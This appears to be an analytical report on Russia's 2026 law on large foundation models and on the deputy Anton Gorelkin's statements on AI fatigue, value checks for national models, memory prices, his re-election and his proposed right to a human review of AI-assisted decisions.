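The law is much narrower than the draft that officials published on 18 March. The draft covered the whole cycle of developing, deploying and using AI, according to BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026). A presidential council on civil law objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists what the drafters then removed, including a ban on cross-border AI services and rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. The final law has 13 articles and leaves most of the detail to the government.

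The law applies to "large foundation models", which are programs with at least 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that can perform many kinds of intellectual task at roughly human level or better and can serve as a basis for other software. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives YandexGPT, Sber's GigaChat and ChatGPT as examples. The law does not cover narrower programs, such as a website's recommendation system.

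Two categories of model can receive special treatment, "sovereign" and "national". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) and Denuo describe the differences:

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A Russian company carries out every stage | A Russian company determines the essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed under an open-source licence |
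| Reproducibility | The developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training | No equivalent requirement |

The other conditions are the same for both. The Russian state or Russian citizens without a second nationality must control more than half of the developer's votes. The model must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. It must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure the government will set.

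Most developers can realistically aim for the national category. Almost all of Russia's major AI systems are based on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews. The outlet interpreted the law as an unintended admission of how little "sovereign AI" the country has. A Russian company can build on an open Chinese model such as Qwen or DeepSeek and apply for national status.

Developers of sovereign or national models can get state support and easier access to data. They can also train their models on copyrighted works without infringing copyright, if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely available. The largest benefit may be a protected market, because the government can restrict certain uses to these models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) mentions state information systems as a sensitive area. The law does not otherwise ban foreign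 models.

Labelling AI-generated audio and video is voluntary, but large platforms will have to give users a way to do it. The rules on labelling and on the two categories take effect on 1 March 2027. Systems running by then can keep using other models until 1 September 2032 if their data stays in Russia.

### Tired users

On 20 August, during the election campaign, Gorelkin wrote on his Max channel about research by the web analytics company Similarweb that reported early signs of AI fatigue among young Americans. He thought this was an exaggeration. He wrote that there was no "zoomer" movement against AI, only a decline in young people's interest in AI assistants, and that the number of chatbot users aged 18 to 24 had fallen by 6% in two years.

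Gorelkin said that part of the internet audience was tired of AI tools, although Парламентская газета wrote "users are tired" in its headline, without that qualification. He expected some people to use chatbots to find information and others to go straight to websites they knew. He wrote that there would be no "one continuous AI", just as there had been no "one continuous television". The second phrase alludes to the 1980 Soviet film *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears*, in which a character predicts that television will replace books, cinema and theatre.

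That is a moderate forecast, but the evidence for it is thin. A small decline in one age group in the United States is a poor guide to Russian users, and young people may use fewer separate chatbots because search engines and phones now have AI built in.

### The cultural code and honest answers

At the Eastern Economic Forum, an annual business conference in Vladivostok, Gorelkin said on 2 September that he wanted a single transparent procedure for judging whether models comply with Russian values. He said a national model should fit Russia's "cultural code" and its people's shared outlook, know its memes and understand its humour.

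He also named intellectual honesty as one of the main criteria. Парламентская газета reported his view that Russian models should give honest and unambiguous answers on any subject and not rely on memorised phrases or "primitive" restrictions. He probably had in mind chatbots that answer political questions with a stock refusal.

For most questions, a model can satisfy both demands. It can understand a Russian joke without misleading anyone. The official list of traditional values, in a decree Putin signed in November 2022, is also broad. It includes human dignity, mercy and justice as well as patriotism and strong families. A model's answer about divorce could favour keeping families together and still report the statistics accurately.

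The demands conflict when Russian law punishes the honest answer. UN investigators documented the unlawful killing of dozens of civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv, while Russian troops held the town in March 2022. Russia's defence ministry denies that its troops were responsible. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison over a YouTube broadcast about the killings. If a user asks a national model who killed the civilians, its developer can choose between several kinds of answer:

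- The model can relay the UN's findings, and risk failing the legal part of the check.
- It can present the ministry's denial as fact, which would pass but would not be honest.
- It can refuse to answer, which is the kind of restriction Gorelkin criticised.
- It can set out both accounts without choosing between them. This might be the best compromise, but Gorelkin asked for unambiguous answers, and it could still be legally risky.

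Gorelkin wanted candid answers on "any subject", but a model that has to pass a values test can give them on most subjects, not all. The exceptions are the subjects on which users have the most reason to doubt a state-approved model.

The check also has a practical problem. *Госдума России приняла закон*, a news post on the Russian software community site LINUX.ORG.RU, singled out one requirement as the law's oddest novelty: confirming that a set of numbers, the model's weights, complies with spiritual and moral values. Nobody can determine a model's values from its weights with any confidence, so officials will presumably have to ask the model questions and grade its answers.

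Publishing the questions would let developers train their models on them and produce the memorised phrases that Gorelkin dislikes, but keeping everything secret would make the procedure opaque. Another option could be to publish the grading rules and some sample questions but keep the real questions confidential. Gorelkin does not seem to have said which he prefers, and the decision belongs to the government.

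### Dearer memory and cheap smartphones

On 25 September, Gorelkin wrote on Max that even the most convinced techno-optimists were feeling the drawbacks of AI. He warned of a "potential threat" to the intellectual level and cognitive abilities of new generations, but most of the post was about the price of electronics. His argument, as Парламентская газета summarised it, had four steps:

1. Companies in the global AI race plan to build so many data centres that demand for memory chips has reached a record.
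2. Memory is therefore rapidly becoming more expensive.
3. Phone makers have to abandon their budget models, so there will be no more cheap smartphones.
4. Consumers in developing countries will suffer most, because a smartphone will become a luxury they can't afford.

He added that other electronics would also become more expensive and that devices were getting worse because manufacturers were trying to save money instead of developing new features.

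The first two steps match what happened in the memory market. Prices rose steeply from late 2025. That December, the American manufacturer Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets, citing demand from AI data centres.

The third step is partly right, because more expensive memory does hurt cheap phones most. If the memory in every phone costs $20 more, covering that raises the price of a $100 phone by 20%, but a $1,000 phone by only 2%. Some budget models will then no longer be worth making. But "no more cheap smartphones" is too strong, because memory prices have fallen sharply after past shortages, once manufacturers added capacity. Buyers can also turn to second-hand phones.

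Gorelkin blamed the rise in memory prices on companies in the global AI race but did not discuss Russia's part in that race. The July law encourages Russian developers to build large models and run them in Russian data centres, which also need memory. Russia's share of world demand is small, so this hardly affects his explanation, but Russian policy does support the kind of building he complained about.

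The harms he described are economic and cognitive. Neither this post nor press reports of his statements of 20 August, 2 September and 19 October mention superintelligence, loss of human control over AI or catastrophic risk.

### The election and the new committee

The Duma election took place from 18 to 20 September. Gorelkin won the Kemerovo district, now No. 102, with 69.16% of the vote, three percentage points more than in 2021. Artyom Nikolaev of the nationalist party LDPR came second with 8.39%, and the Communist Alexei Gorshkov won 8.23%, according to *Кто набрал в Кузбассе больше всех на выборах* (2026) from the Kemerovo news site VSE42.

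Gorelkin's result was almost identical to his party's. United Russia's list won 69.27% across Kuzbass, and its candidates in the region's three other districts won between 61.71% and 68.78%, VSE42 reported. This again suggests that he owes his seat mainly to the party's nomination, and his views on AI are unlikely to have made much difference.

The new Duma met on 30 September and created a committee on digital development and artificial intelligence. Deputies elected Alexander Sidyakin, a United Russia member of the previous Duma, to chair it. The committee covers AI, digital platforms, online marketplaces and unmanned systems such as drones, according to Кашеварова (2026) in *В Госдуме IX созыва создали комитет по ИИ и цифровому развитию*.

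Boyarsky thought that supporting and introducing AI was a big enough task to justify a separate committee, Кондратьева reported.

Gorelkin stayed on Boyarsky's committee and was reappointed at the same rank on 13 October. He lost some of his potential influence over AI, however, because AI bills will now normally go to a committee that he does not help to lead. His committee still handles the personal data law, which matters for the proposal he made on 19 October.

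### The right to a human review

On 19 October, Gorelkin proposed that people should be able to have a human specialist reconsider a decision made with the help of AI. RT's *Депутат Горелкин предложил защитить россиян от решений, принятых ИИ* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Газета.Ru, sets out four elements:

- Organisations would have to warn people in advance that an algorithm will help to assess their circumstances.
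- Anyone affected could ask for a human review, and the organisation would have 30 days to deal with the request.
- The specialist responsible would have to write a short justification of the decision independently.
- The law would forbid the practice of a person simply agreeing with the program's conclusion.

Gorelkin said these guarantees were especially important for dismissals, loan applications and benefits. RT reported the proposal as a statement, not as a bill.

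Suppose a self-employed decorator applies for a loan of 500,000 rubles. She receives most of her income between May and October. Before assessing her, the bank tells her that it uses a scoring program. The program gives her a low score because she had almost no deposits for four months, so the bank refuses the loan. She asks for a review.

An employee now has to review her application afresh. He might notice that her income follows the same pattern every year and easily covers the repayments, and approve the loan. Or he might find that she has too many other debts, and refuse. Either way, he has to write down his own reasons, and "the score was too low" would presumably not be enough.

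It is unclear whether the bank would have to show her those reasons. This matters because Russia's consumer credit law generally lets a lender refuse a loan without explaining why. If the bank keeps the justification in its files, a regulator or court may be able to use it, but the decorator won't learn from it what to correct before she applies again.

Article 16 of the personal data law, No. 152-FZ, already gives her some protection. It generally bans decisions based exclusively on automated processing of personal data if they have legal consequences for a person or otherwise affect their rights and legitimate interests. It makes exceptions when the person consents in writing or when another federal law permits such decisions and protects the person's rights.

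| | Article 16 of 152-FZ | Gorelkin's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those based exclusively on automated processing | Those made with the help of AI |
| What people learn | How the decision is made, its possible legal consequences and how to protect their rights | That an algorithm will take part, before it does |
| Challenge | The person can object | The person can ask for a human review |
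| Time limit | 30 days | 30 days |
| Who reconsiders | The organisation; the article does not specify a person | A human specialist |
| Written justification | The organisation reports the result of the objection | The specialist writes their own reasons |

The 30-day limit and the right to object therefore already exist. The most important addition is the wider range of decisions covered. If a bank employee looks at the decorator's score and clicks "refuse", the bank can argue that the decision was not *exclusively* automated and that Article 16 does not apply. Gorelkin's version would still cover the decorator. It would also stop the bank from answering an objection by running the same program again.

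The European Union, which Svetlichnaya (2025) describes as a pioneer of AI regulation in *Approaches adopted to the “right to contest” AI decisions*, has had to deal with the same gap. Its data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The court widened the meaning of an automated decision, whereas Gorelkin would extend the right to decisions in which a person also takes part.

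His ban on mere approval would matter even more in dismissals. AI cannot dismiss anyone by itself in Russia because the employer or an authorised person has to make the decision, the lawyer Sergei Zhorin told Life.ru in *Нейросеть вам не начальник* (2026). A person already signs every dismissal, and the ban would require that person to think about the decision before signing.

Advance notice might add less. Igor Ogorodov, a university lecturer quoted in REGIONS.ru's *Отказ мог принять не только рекрутер* (2026), says a job applicant can already find out whether an employer used automated screening and whether it influenced a rejection. But the applicant has to suspect it and ask, while Gorelkin would require the organisation to disclose it first.

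The ban on mere approval would also be the hardest part to enforce. An employee under time pressure can reword the program's reasoning or ask a chatbot to write the justification, and an inspector reading one file could not easily tell. An inspector would learn more by checking how often reviewers overturn the program's decisions. If they almost never do, either the program is very good or the reviews are a formality, and a sample of files could show which.

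Proper reviews would cost money, but probably not a prohibitive amount. If a bank refuses 100,000 applications a month, 5% of those applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the bank would need 2,500 hours of work a month, or about 16 full-time employees. The cost would rise quickly if refused applicants routinely requested reviews. 30 days may also be too long for someone who needs the money for an urgent repair, or who has lost a benefit that pays for food.

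Gorelkin could pursue most of this by amending Article 16, since his committee is still responsible for personal data. The July AI law is less suitable because it covers only large foundation models, and a bank's scoring program can be far smaller.

RT also reported that the Duma was considering a separate law on AI and civil law, which would divide responsibility for errors between the employee, the organisation and the model's creator. The government had dropped its own liability rules from the AI bill before the Duma passed it. If deputies take up liability again, the bill could well go to Sidyakin's committee. Two different committees would then handle a refused borrower's right to a review and her right to compensation.
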